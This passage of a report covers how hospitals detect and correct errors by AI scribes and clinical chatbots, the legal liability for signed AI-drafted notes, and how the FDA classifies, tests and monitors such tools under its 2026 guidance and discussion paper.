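The note also needs correcting. The doctor could have edited the draft before sign-off, but after that hospitals normally add a dated correction and keep the original text, because other people may have acted on it. The correction may not reach the medication list, a referral letter or the bill, which could all still show the tablet, so someone has to tell the cardiologist and the pharmacy. Someone should also call the patient to ask whether she has started taking it again. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often can't see that an AI tool was involved, so they are unlikely to report its errors.

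The hospital then needs to find out whether other patients have the same problem. Suppose the maker updated the scribe two weeks ago and the hospital has since produced 6,000 notes. The hospital could use a judge to check only whether each note lists a medicine that the patient said she had stopped. This would cost $30 at half a cent a note, the price of a basic judge in the August benchmark. Staff would then read the flagged notes and a random sample of the others, since the judge will miss some cases.

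The hospital also sends the maker the transcript, the draft and the version number, if it has them. Such reports can lead to specific fixes. A Canvas Medical user reported that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric history as the patient's own. The company traced the fault to vague instructions about identifying speakers, rewrote them and switched to a speech-recognition model that was better at telling speakers apart.

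Other hospitals may be using the same faulty version of a tool. In August 2026 the patient safety nonprofit ECRI opened its problem reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). By November it had begun to receive reports.

If the fault is serious or widespread, someone has to decide whether to suspend the scribe. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back. The governance handbook chapter *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends deciding at first deployment what criteria would justify taking a tool offline, before anyone has a reason to argue that a problem is tolerable.

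Suspending an AI scribe is fairly easy because doctors can write their own notes, although this takes them longer. A hospital could also suspend it only for visits where medication changes. Returning to an earlier version is harder because the scribe's maker usually runs the software, and the company behind the foundation model may have withdrawn the old model. Before bringing the scribe back, the hospital should retest it on stored cases, including the ones that went wrong.

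### Stopping a note or auditing it later

The overnight judge in this example found the error after the doctor had signed. A hospital could run the judge before the doctor signs and hold any flagged draft until the doctor has dealt with the flag. This can prevent harm that an audit would find only after it had happened, but a busy clinician then has to see every false alarm.

The delay is minor for notes. An LLM judge in one of the earlier studies took 22 seconds per summary, and many doctors sign their notes hours after the visit. The delay matters more for a tool that answers questions while the doctor waits. ChatEHR usually responds in under 20 seconds but can take up to 50 for a large record, mostly because it has to assemble the record. A check that had to assemble a large record again could add more than half a minute.

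Checking a note with software costs the same before sign-off as in a later audit. At the benchmark's prices, checking a million notes would cost about $5,000 with a basic judge, $150,000 with the single fact-listing prompt run three times per note, and $450,000 with the fact-listing pipeline. A hospital that wants to stop errors before sign-off has to check every note, but an audit can use a sample. Running the pipeline on 5% of the notes would cost $22,500.

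False alarms are the larger problem. The table shows what the rates that Fox and colleagues measured on real scribe notes would mean for a doctor who writes 20 notes a day.

| Method | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Notes with a missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Single prompt | 2.6 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Single prompt, new threshold | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A doctor who gets four apparently useless warnings a day may start to dismiss them all, even if some of them turn out to be correct. *Evaluation and Monitoring* says this alert fatigue tends to appear well before any measurable harm to patients. The handbook suggests reviewing the number of alerts per user every week. It also recommends shadow deployment, in which the hospital runs the judge on live notes for a time and counts the flags without showing them to anyone.

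Warnings before a decision can help, as they did in the trial of traffic-light ratings. But half of the AI recommendations in that trial were wrong, so warnings were useful far more often than they would be in a clinic. A reasonable compromise is to hold back a draft only for errors that are dangerous and quick to verify, such as a drug or allergy that contradicts the transcript, and leave everything else to a later audit. Judges are also better at detecting contradictions than omissions.

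### Deleted recordings and missing logs

Kaiser Permanente does not keep its scribe recordings. Deleting them protects patients, since a recording may include family members or remarks that nobody meant to put in the record, and a stolen archive would expose all of it. But once the audio is gone, nobody can check whether the speech recognition got a drug's name wrong. Even a hospital that keeps recordings for seven days will have audio for less than a quarter of the month's visits if it reviews notes once a month.

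A hospital could delete most recordings quickly and keep a random sample until reviewers have finished with it. It would need to tell patients and restrict access. If many patients refused, the sample might no longer be representative, particularly if people were more likely to refuse after discussing something sensitive.

A tool's maker often holds other evidence needed for monitoring. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* describes hospitals as outsourcing the "first mile" of documentation to proprietary systems. In the Davis pilot, the hospital relied on its vendor for editing data and got it for only about one note in eight. Stanford built ChatEHR itself, so it has logs of every session and can test a new model before switching to it. Few hospitals have the engineers to do the same.

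Other hospitals have to secure access in their contracts. Joyce and colleagues recommend requiring vendors to highlight version changes that may affect patient safety. A hospital that wants to investigate errors would also need the transcript and unedited draft of each note, the versions of the scribe and its foundation model, and permission to share what it finds. Contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many hospitals have these rights.

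Hospitals struggle to get even basic information about AI tools they are considering buying. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems and AI companies, asked 15 health systems how they review a tool before buying it. The health systems spent two weeks to two months on each review, and much of that time was spent dealing with missing documents and repeated requests to the vendor, according to CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

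### Hospitals without a monitoring team

Small hospitals are unlikely to have a team like Stanford's or Duke's. The AMA advises that a monitoring team should include at least a clinician, a data scientist or statistician who knows the tool, and an administrative leader (Henry, 2025, *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What's next?*). A rural hospital may not employ a data scientist. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring, and that no off-the-shelf software can track performance continuously and detect drift.

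*Beyond Time Saved* suggests a method that needs no special staff. For one visit in 20, the clinician writes or dictates her own short note before looking at the AI draft, then compares the two. Writing first prevents the draft from influencing what she remembers. A doctor with 20 patients a day would do this once a day, which might take four or five minutes if her own note took as long as the average note in the UCLA trial.

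A practice with five doctors would get about 100 comparisons a month. These are far too few to detect a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%, but they could reveal a common fault, such as an AI scribe that regularly leaves out what patients say about their home life. The same paper recommends routinely checking visits where an omission would matter most, including first consultations and conversations about a serious diagnosis.

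### What the Coalition for Health AI has delivered

Pooling results would help small hospitals most, because a hundred practices with 100 comparisons each could together detect what none could detect alone. CHAI announced a national registry of health AI tools in February 2025, and 36 organisations now back it. That year CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said health systems would use the registry to share monitoring results on common measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Eleven health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and Stanford, were to choose the measures.

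So far, the registry has mainly provided model cards, standard forms in which makers describe a tool's intended use, performance and risks. CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026) says a test version opened in late 2025, with more members due to join in early 2026. The scribe maker Nabla has published a card, and Aidoc has published one for software that detects brain bleeds. The cards put basic information in one place, which should shorten the search that held up the 15 health systems.

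A model card contains what the maker reports about its own product. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* notes that the registry doesn't test whether a model works on a hospital's own patients, and CHAI says it does not certify products. CHAI's August 2026 account of the registry mentions no shared monitoring results, and it lists continuous monitoring and incident response among the topics buyers still need to raise beyond the card.

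CHAI has fewer than ten core staff and relies on members' working groups. In May 2026 it released guides to AI governance written by more than 150 people from over 100 organisations (Pennic, 2026, *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks*). In December, Anderson still thought the industry's biggest obstacle was the lack of proof that healthcare AI tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

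The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations. The College sends each organisation its own results and can spot wider trends sooner than one hospital could. AI scribes would be harder to cover, because hospitals would first have to agree on what counts as an error in a note.

### Who is liable for a signed draft?

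There is little case law on AI-drafted notes, so courts would probably apply general American malpractice law, which varies by state. A clinician who signs a note takes responsibility for its contents. If an error in it injures a patient, the main question is whether she took reasonable care. Official guidance on scribes doesn't define how much checking is reasonable, so a court would have to decide, probably with expert witnesses, whether a doctor who reread the draft but not the transcript had done enough.

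The hospital may be liable as well. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and a hospital can be negligent itself, for example if it keeps using an AI scribe that it knows is leaving allergies out of notes. Claims against the maker are harder to predict, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. The contract between the hospital and the maker may settle which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind the patient.

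A monitoring record can raise or lower a hospital's legal risk, depending mostly on how the hospital responded to it. Suppose a monitoring chart shows that an AI scribe's serious errors doubled in June. If the hospital suspended the scribe within days and searched for affected patients, the chart is evidence of reasonable care. If it did nothing until September, the same chart shows that it knew about the danger. A hospital that doesn't monitor creates no such evidence, but an injured patient could argue that it should have been monitoring, and that argument gets stronger as more hospitals monitor.

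The law gives some protection to hospitals that look for errors. Under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, material that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation is generally confidential and can't be used in a lawsuit. This doesn't cover the medical record itself, and it may not cover a dashboard that the hospital keeps for other purposes. Courts also generally don't accept a repair made after an injury as proof of earlier negligence, so suspending an AI scribe should not by itself count against the hospital. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider further protections, because fear of lawsuits discourages hospitals from reporting AI errors and sharing what they learn.

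Warnings before sign-off create a legal risk for the doctor. If the software logs every flag she dismisses, a patient's lawyer may be able to show that it warned her about the error that caused the injury. At the pipeline's rates on real notes, about seven in ten of its flags would look wrong, so she would have good reason to dismiss most of them. A court could not judge whether ignoring the one correct flag was careless unless the log also included those false alarms.

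## Which of these tools does the FDA oversee today, and what must their makers report?

The FDA does not regulate AI scribes that only draft notes, and decision-support tools for clinicians can stay outside its oversight if they meet four conditions. Software that advises patients about a disease is usually a medical device. Makers have to report injuries to the FDA only if their tool is a device. By autumn 2026, the agency had not authorised any device that it counts as generative AI.

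### What makes software a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is broadly a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA infers this intent from labels, advertising and other statements. Two products built on the same foundation model can therefore differ in whether they are legally medical devices.

In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition. Section 520(o) of the Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code, lists them:

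- administrative support, such as billing and scheduling
- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to any disease
- electronic patient records
- storage and display of laboratory results and other device data
- decision support for clinicians, under certain conditions

The law treats each function of a product separately. If a product combines an excluded function with a device function, the FDA can't regulate the excluded function as a device, though it may consider how it affects the device function. If a scribe product writes the note, prepares the bill and suggests a diagnosis, each of those three functions must therefore be classified separately.

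### Where the January 2026 guidance draws the line

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the decision-support exclusion. A function must meet all four of the exclusion's conditions to fall outside the device definition.

| Condition | Software that fails it |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors | Checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes for low blood sugar |
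| It works from medical information, such as records, guidelines and studies | Bases a diagnosis on sources that nobody can verify |
| It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing it | Tells a patient how much insulin to take |
| It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |

The new guidance replaced a 2022 version that some critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought too strict. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), they argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress had not written into the law.

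The main change concerns tools that give one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still considers a specific answer to be a directive, which makes the tool a device. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the tool meets the other conditions, the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, it would not enforce them for software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. If the same software also analysed laboratory signals to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

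This policy is called enforcement discretion. The antibiotic tool is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules without a new law. Unless it does, the tool's maker has no practical duty to seek authorisation or report injuries.

The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", and doctors often disagree about whether a patient has only one reasonable option. A language model may give one confident answer when there are several good ones. The maker has to judge in advance whether its tool will stay within the policy, although it can't test every question a clinician might ask.

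### Four tools under these rules

The table applies the general rules to four common products. The FDA could decide differently about a particular product after reviewing its details.

| Tool | Probable position | What could make it a regulated device |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Outside the device rules | Interpreting the patient's record or voice to make a diagnosis |
| Scribe that suggests diagnoses or orders | Suggestions count as decision support, and the notes stay outside | Urgent alerts, or orders that no clinician approves |
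| Chatbot for clinicians | Outside if it meets all four conditions | Reading scans or advising on emergencies |
| Chatbot for patients | A device if its maker intends it to advise on disease | Already a device, unless it offers only wellness advice or general conversation |

A scribe that only drafts notes relies on the exclusion for patient records. This exclusion applies only if clinicians create or review the records, the records are part of certified health software, and the software function does not interpret them to diagnose or treat disease. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* says the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against uncertified software that meets the other two requirements.

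Scribes fit this exclusion imperfectly, because Congress described software that transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, and a language model also selects and rewords. A scribe that writes "gastroenteritis" because the doctor said it has recorded a diagnosis, but one that infers gastroenteritis from the symptoms has interpreted them. The exclusion depends on what the maker intends the software to do, however, so an occasional fabricated diagnosis does not necessarily make a scribe a device.

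At a March town hall, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software that uses voice characteristics to make recommendations about mental health would probably be a device because it analyses a signal. A scribe could therefore write down that a patient feels low, but its maker would probably need FDA authorisation if it also inferred depression from her tone.

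If a scribe suggests a diagnosis, that function must meet the decision-support conditions to stay outside the definition of a medical device. After the visit about dizziness, for instance, the software might list anaemia and low blood pressure as possible causes and quote the remarks that support each one. The doctor can weigh these suggestions, so this function could qualify. If the software ordered a blood test by itself, it would replace her judgment.

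A clinician's chatbot is harder to classify because the user chooses the task. A doctor might ask about long-term treatment for high blood pressure, then about a patient with signs of a stroke. The maker can state that the product is not for emergencies, but the chatbot still accepts both questions. When deciding whether software is a device, the FDA looks at whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation. According to the agency, use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

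Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers can't use the decision-support exclusion, no matter how well it explains them. But MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots, even though people ask them medical questions. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI that gives users personal wellness advice and said the feature didn't need FDA review.

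AI-drafted portal messages fall between the two kinds of chatbot. The maker can argue that its software supports a clinician if a nurse reviews each draft, but that argument fails if the software sends the reply without review.

### Independent review in a short appointment

The independent-review condition is meant to keep clinicians from relying mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data it uses and how its logic applies to the patient. The software should also point out missing information and put the most important details first.

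The FDA says automation bias gets worse in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information, so a tool for time-critical decisions fails the condition. But a doctor with 20 patients a day is short of time even when none of them is in danger. If she can spare two minutes to check an answer, she can read about 480 words, or roughly two abstracts, but not the cited papers.

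The condition concerns whether the maker intends the software to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. It does not require evidence that they do so in practice, or that they catch errors when they do. In the experiments, physicians often accepted wrong advice even though no emergency rushed them.

A language model's answer is harder for a doctor to check than a risk calculator's. A calculator can display its formula, and the doctor can compare each input with the chart. A language model can explain its answer, but it generates the explanation too, and the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Citations help only if the doctor opens them and notices when a source doesn't support the claim.

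At the town hall, the official said that a tool that uses a language model may meet the condition if it "can sufficiently enable" a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA has no specific advice on what usability testing would show this, but it may ask a maker for test results if it doubts that a product qualifies. A maker that decides its product is not a device doesn't have to submit anything for the FDA to check.

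There is a reasonable case for this light approach. Doctors have long consulted textbooks and colleagues without checking every source, and reviewing each new reference tool would delay useful ones. Congress also wrote the condition into law, so the FDA can't replace it with a test of how well clinicians catch errors. But the case is stronger for software that matches a patient to a published guideline than for a chatbot that writes a new answer each time.

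### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that use generative AI, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive after the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026. By early December, there was no sign that it had since authorised one.

On June 25, 2026, the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The product helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared a product called UpDoc on December 23, 2025 through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

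The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes an app in which patients report their blood glucose and symptoms by voice or text. A clinician sets the dosing rules, and the software calculates instructions from them. The summary does not mention a language model. It lists studies of how people use the app but no clinical study.

*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the device consultancy Innolitics, could not establish whether the announcement referred to this clearance or a newer one. Innolitics thinks that, if it was the same product, the language model probably collects facts and passes them to fixed dosing software. The main danger would then be that the model misunderstands a fact, rather than that it invents a dose. For example, if a patient says her glucose is 115 and the model records 150, the software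 would calculate a dose for 150.

An FDA pilot called TEMPO also lets companies offer generative devices to patients without authorisation, so that they can first collect data from real use. Innolitics describes one of these devices, Limbic's Unpacked, as already on the market. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to a few generative tools, including two that draft chest X-ray reports. That status gives makers closer contact with the agency and faster review, but does not permit them to sell the tools.

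### What the maker of a device must do

Makers of devices have to follow rules on premarket review, labelling, registration and quality, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* sets out. These are the main duties once a device is in use:

| Duty | What the maker does | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Investigates complaints and corrects their causes | Continuous |
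| Event reports | Reports deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | 30 calendar days after learning of the event |
| Recall reports | Tells the FDA about a correction or removal that reduces a health risk | 10 working days after starting it |
| Section 522 surveillance | Studies the device in use if the FDA orders it | Plan within 30 days, study under way within 15 months |
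| Change control | Seeks clearance for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | Before the change |

The Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect in February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485. It covers design, testing and complaints for every kind of device. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate for generated text or the number of outputs to sample, so each maker has to set both.

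Hospitals must also report deaths linked to a device to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days. Doctors' offices have no such duty, although many decision-support questions come up there.

Section 522 is the FDA's closest existing power to the regular sampling described earlier. The FDA can use it for moderate- and high-risk devices on certain grounds, such as when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The agency could order a maker to have clinicians check a random sample of outputs. But each order covers particular devices and usually lasts no more than three years, so these orders suit a specific safety question better than permanent monitoring.

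A software fix can count as a recall even if nobody returns the device. Makers start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study in which recalls of AI devices were uncommon and clustered soon after clearance. Most of the recalls involved products without clinical validation. This pattern suggests that some faults escape premarket review, but it can't show that a clinical study would have caught them.

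A predetermined change control plan lets a maker update a device without a new submission for each change, if the changes are consistent with the plan. The FDA confirmed this in UpDoc's clearance letter. UpDoc's plan includes new languages, new insulin products and new ways of entering data. The maker must retest the software after each change, pass every automated test, and tell users what changed.

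UpDoc's plan requires the dosing logic to stay fixed, according to its public summary. The summary does not mention replacing a language model or rewording its prompt. If a tool generates its advice with a language model, those changes would be the most likely to alter it. The maker of such a tool would need to show the FDA in advance how it would test a new model, or submit the change if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

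### Why event reports miss AI errors

The FDA has published event reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Researchers found 489 reported events among about 690 FDA-cleared AI devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These events involved only 36 of the devices. The other 95% may have been safe or little used, or their faults may have gone unreported.

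Reports often contain too little detail to tell whether the AI was to blame. In a separate review of 429 reports about AI devices, 108 described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another 148 had too little information to tell. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on about 950 devices from 2010 to 2023 and found the reporting system insufficient for assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI devices.

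An event report starts when someone notices harm or a malfunction and connects it to the device. A doctor who follows a plausible but wrong suggestion may blame the disease when the patient gets worse, and a doctor who corrects an error may not think it needs reporting.

Single reports also can't show that a tool has become less accurate. Suppose a maker states that its software detects 95% of dangerous drug interactions, and an update lowers that to 85%. Among 1,000 dangerous interactions, the number missed would rise from 50 to 150, but each miss would look like one of the 50 the maker had told users to expect. The database also doesn't record how often people used the software, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports.

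The FDA's definition of a malfunction includes a failure to meet performance specifications, so a fall in performance from 95% to 85% might qualify. The device developer StarFish Medical therefore probably overstates the problem when it argues that companies can't report drift or poor predictions because these are not technically malfunctions. But to report such a fall, someone would first have to measure it, which requires the kind of sampling that event reporting doesn't provide.

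### Rules for tools outside the FDA's remit

Several other laws apply to scribes and decision-support tools that are not devices. The most closely related programme certifies health-record software. Under a 2024 rule from the federal health IT office, makers of certified records had to give users information about the predictive decision-support tools they supplied, including training data, known risks and test results. In December 2025, the office proposed dropping these disclosures. Even with them, the rule did not require anyone to report injuries.

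Some states require clinics or practitioners to tell patients about some uses of AI. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can omit the label if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message, so the flawed replies that physicians approved in the portal-message simulation would not have needed one. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients and to review the records the AI creates.

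Consumer protection law covers false claims about accuracy. In 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised hospital patients' charts. He alleged that the company had misled hospitals by advertising a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing. By the 3/n rule, supporting such a claim would take about 300,000 outputs with no severe hallucinations. Hospitals can use this kind of law against exaggerated marketing, but it doesn't require makers to measure their error rates.

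McGuireWoods says clinical AI companies also have to consider privacy law and state rules on who may practise medicine. States have more freedom to regulate software that is not a device, because the ban on adding their own safety requirements in the U.S. Code's *State and local requirements respecting devices* (2018) applies only to devices. A state could therefore require the maker of a draft-only scribe to report serious errors, though hospitals in different states might then face different rules.

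The remaining gap is largest for scribes. If the woman with dizziness faints after taking the blood pressure tablet that the scribe wrongly listed, the hospital may choose to report the error to ECRI. But no federal device rule requires the scribe's maker to tell the FDA, look for the same fault in other hospitals or warn them about it. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper does not change this because it is nonbinding and leaves the decision-support policy as it was, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

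Congress allowed the government to bring an excluded record-keeping or decision-support function back under the device rules if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The government must publish its evidence, take public comments for at least 30 days, and consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the software's recommendations. The studies of missed errors would be relevant to that decision, but evidence of injured patients would be harder to find because the makers of excluded software don't have to report injuries.

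## How might the FDA validate generative tools and watch them after sale?

The FDA is considering whether to let generative AI devices onto the market with less certainty about their safety if someone monitors them more closely afterwards. It raised the idea on August 18, 2026, in a discussion paper that is not guidance and changes no rules. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Device makers, hospitals, doctors and patient groups disagree about how much the FDA should change and who should do the monitoring.

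### From the 2024 committee to the 2026 paper

In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met for two days to discuss generative devices. According to the FDA's minutes of the second day, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024), the committee wanted automated monitoring that could run at scale and detect drift, fabrications and any resulting harm. It suggested comparing each hospital's data with the tool's training data, combining the outputs of several models, and tracking how often clinicians correct the tool.

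Some participants doubted that automated monitoring was ready. Dale Webster of Google said that generative outputs still needed human judgment, which made monitoring at scale slow and costly. Peter Elkin, a committee member, warned that a clinician's correction may itself be wrong, so corrections are an unreliable standard for judging a tool's outputs.

Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners presented data on a tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. A panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts, but in 1% after radiologists had edited them. Clinicians did worse in most of the experiments described earlier, though the editing radiologists may have had an advantage because the tool was summarising findings in their own reports. Even so, Kottler told the meeting that it is very hard to ask a radiologist to be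 careful on every exam when the error rate is 5%, MedTech Dive reported.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices, including generative ones, once they are in use. The topics included data sources, monitoring tools and the events that should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). Medical Device Network reports that makers had mostly tested their devices on stored cases or fixed benchmarks, and that the FDA noted such tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

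Industry groups replied that the FDA should use its existing quality rules rather than build a new system, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. 24x7 Magazine reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' limited resources.

### Why the paper settles nothing yet

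The FDA's August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions. The FDA states on the paper's web page that the paper proposes no policy and sets no expectations for evidence. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. But the agency began authorising predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law. The first rules for generative devices could likewise appear as conditions attached to a single product.

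Some companies are avoiding regulated uses for now. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive.

### Where a tool falls on the risk grid

A hypothetical chatbot advises people who take blood pressure tablets. A patient who feels dizzy between visits describes her symptoms, and the chatbot tells her whether to keep taking the tablet, call her clinic or go to an emergency department. It runs on another company's foundation model. The chatbot is a medical device because its maker intends it to advise patients about a disease.

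The FDA's two-axis framework would rate the chatbot on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The independence scale runs from giving general information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting with or without a clinician's supervision. The examples below come from the FDA's paper, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

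| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts without a clinician | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A chatbot might begin by explaining that blood pressure tablets can cause dizziness and, six messages later, tell the patient to skip tonight's dose. The FDA would therefore judge it on how realistic conversations develop. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. The chatbot would also rate high for potential harm, because advice to stay at home could be fatal if the dizziness came from internal bleeding.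 Sending every dizzy patient to hospital would not solve this, because the FDA also counts unnecessary referrals as a risk.

The FDA is considering whether to treat tools for patients as riskier than tools for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, objects to presuming that patient tools are riskier. It argues that information for a patient to discuss at her next appointment is much less risky than advice to change a dose immediately. The chatbot would count as high-risk under either approach.

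The Chamber also wants clear criteria and worked examples, since two companies could place similar products differently on the grid. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around them. Covington adds that the FDA has not said how the grid relates to its existing device classes or how much testing each part would require. The chatbot's maker could agree that its product is high-risk and still not know which studies to run.

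### Benchmarks before release

The FDA's proposal for testing before sale borrows from the way doctors qualify. A maker can't test a chatbot on every possible message, just as examiners don't test a medical student on every patient she might meet. The maker would instead test its device on a broad set of skills and then confirm the results in realistic conditions. The tests would cover the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, and not only the foundation model.

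The paper lists ten skills in four groups. A maker would choose the relevant ones for its device.

| Group | Skills | A possible test for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | A patient first mentions black stools, a sign of bleeding, in her fifth message |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | A patient asks about a dose without saying which tablets she takes |
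| Generalisability | Consistency, performance across groups of patients | Patients describe the same symptom in different dialects |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and carrying out tasks safely | The chatbot can cancel a prescription and should ask a person first |

The maker would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Experts independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer would score the answers. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could maintain the test sets. A weakness of public test sets is that a foundation model may have seen the questions and answers during training.

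Choosing the pass mark may be the hardest part. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulation expert's post on a law firm's blog, objects that the FDA discusses testing without explaining how makers should set the requirements a device must meet. A maker would have to decide, for example, whether the chatbot should recognise 95% of emergencies or 99.9%. The FDA suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician, but these are very different standards. If the median nurse missed one emergency in ten when reading patients' messages, a chatbot that missed one in ten would meet the second standard, even though a panel might have caught nearly all of them.

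The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks that show where a device is reliable and where it isn't. The two approaches might produce much the same tests for a chatbot with one narrow purpose, but they would differ more for a product that answers any medical question, because its maker could not list all the tasks.

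### Confirmation with realistic cases

Good benchmark results may not carry over to real patients, so the FDA would also ask for clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device. The chatbot's maker could use them as follows:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The chatbot answers messages that patients sent to a clinic last year.
2. **Shadow deployment.** It answers today's messages, but only the researchers see its answers, and nurses reply as usual.
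3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors hold whole conversations with it.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge how it handled real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from software.
5. **Prospective study.** Patients use it, perhaps in a randomised trial, and researchers follow what happens to them.

Shadow deployment uses current messages from real patients and exposes nobody to bad advice, but it suits some tools better than others. A scribe can draft a complete note in the background because the doctor and patient talk anyway. The chatbot has to ask questions, and in shadow deployment no patient answers them. If it asks about black stools, researchers can't learn what it would have advised after the reply. Actors could answer instead, although they know their symptoms from a script and may describe them more clearly than a worried patient would.

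None of the first three methods shows whether real patients follow the advice. A patient might ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital because the chatbot phrased it too mildly. A prospective study could detect this, but the FDA says it might not require one in every case. The agency asks how makers should choose sample sizes, and the Chamber wants examples of when shadow deployment alone would provide enough evidence.

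### Checks after release

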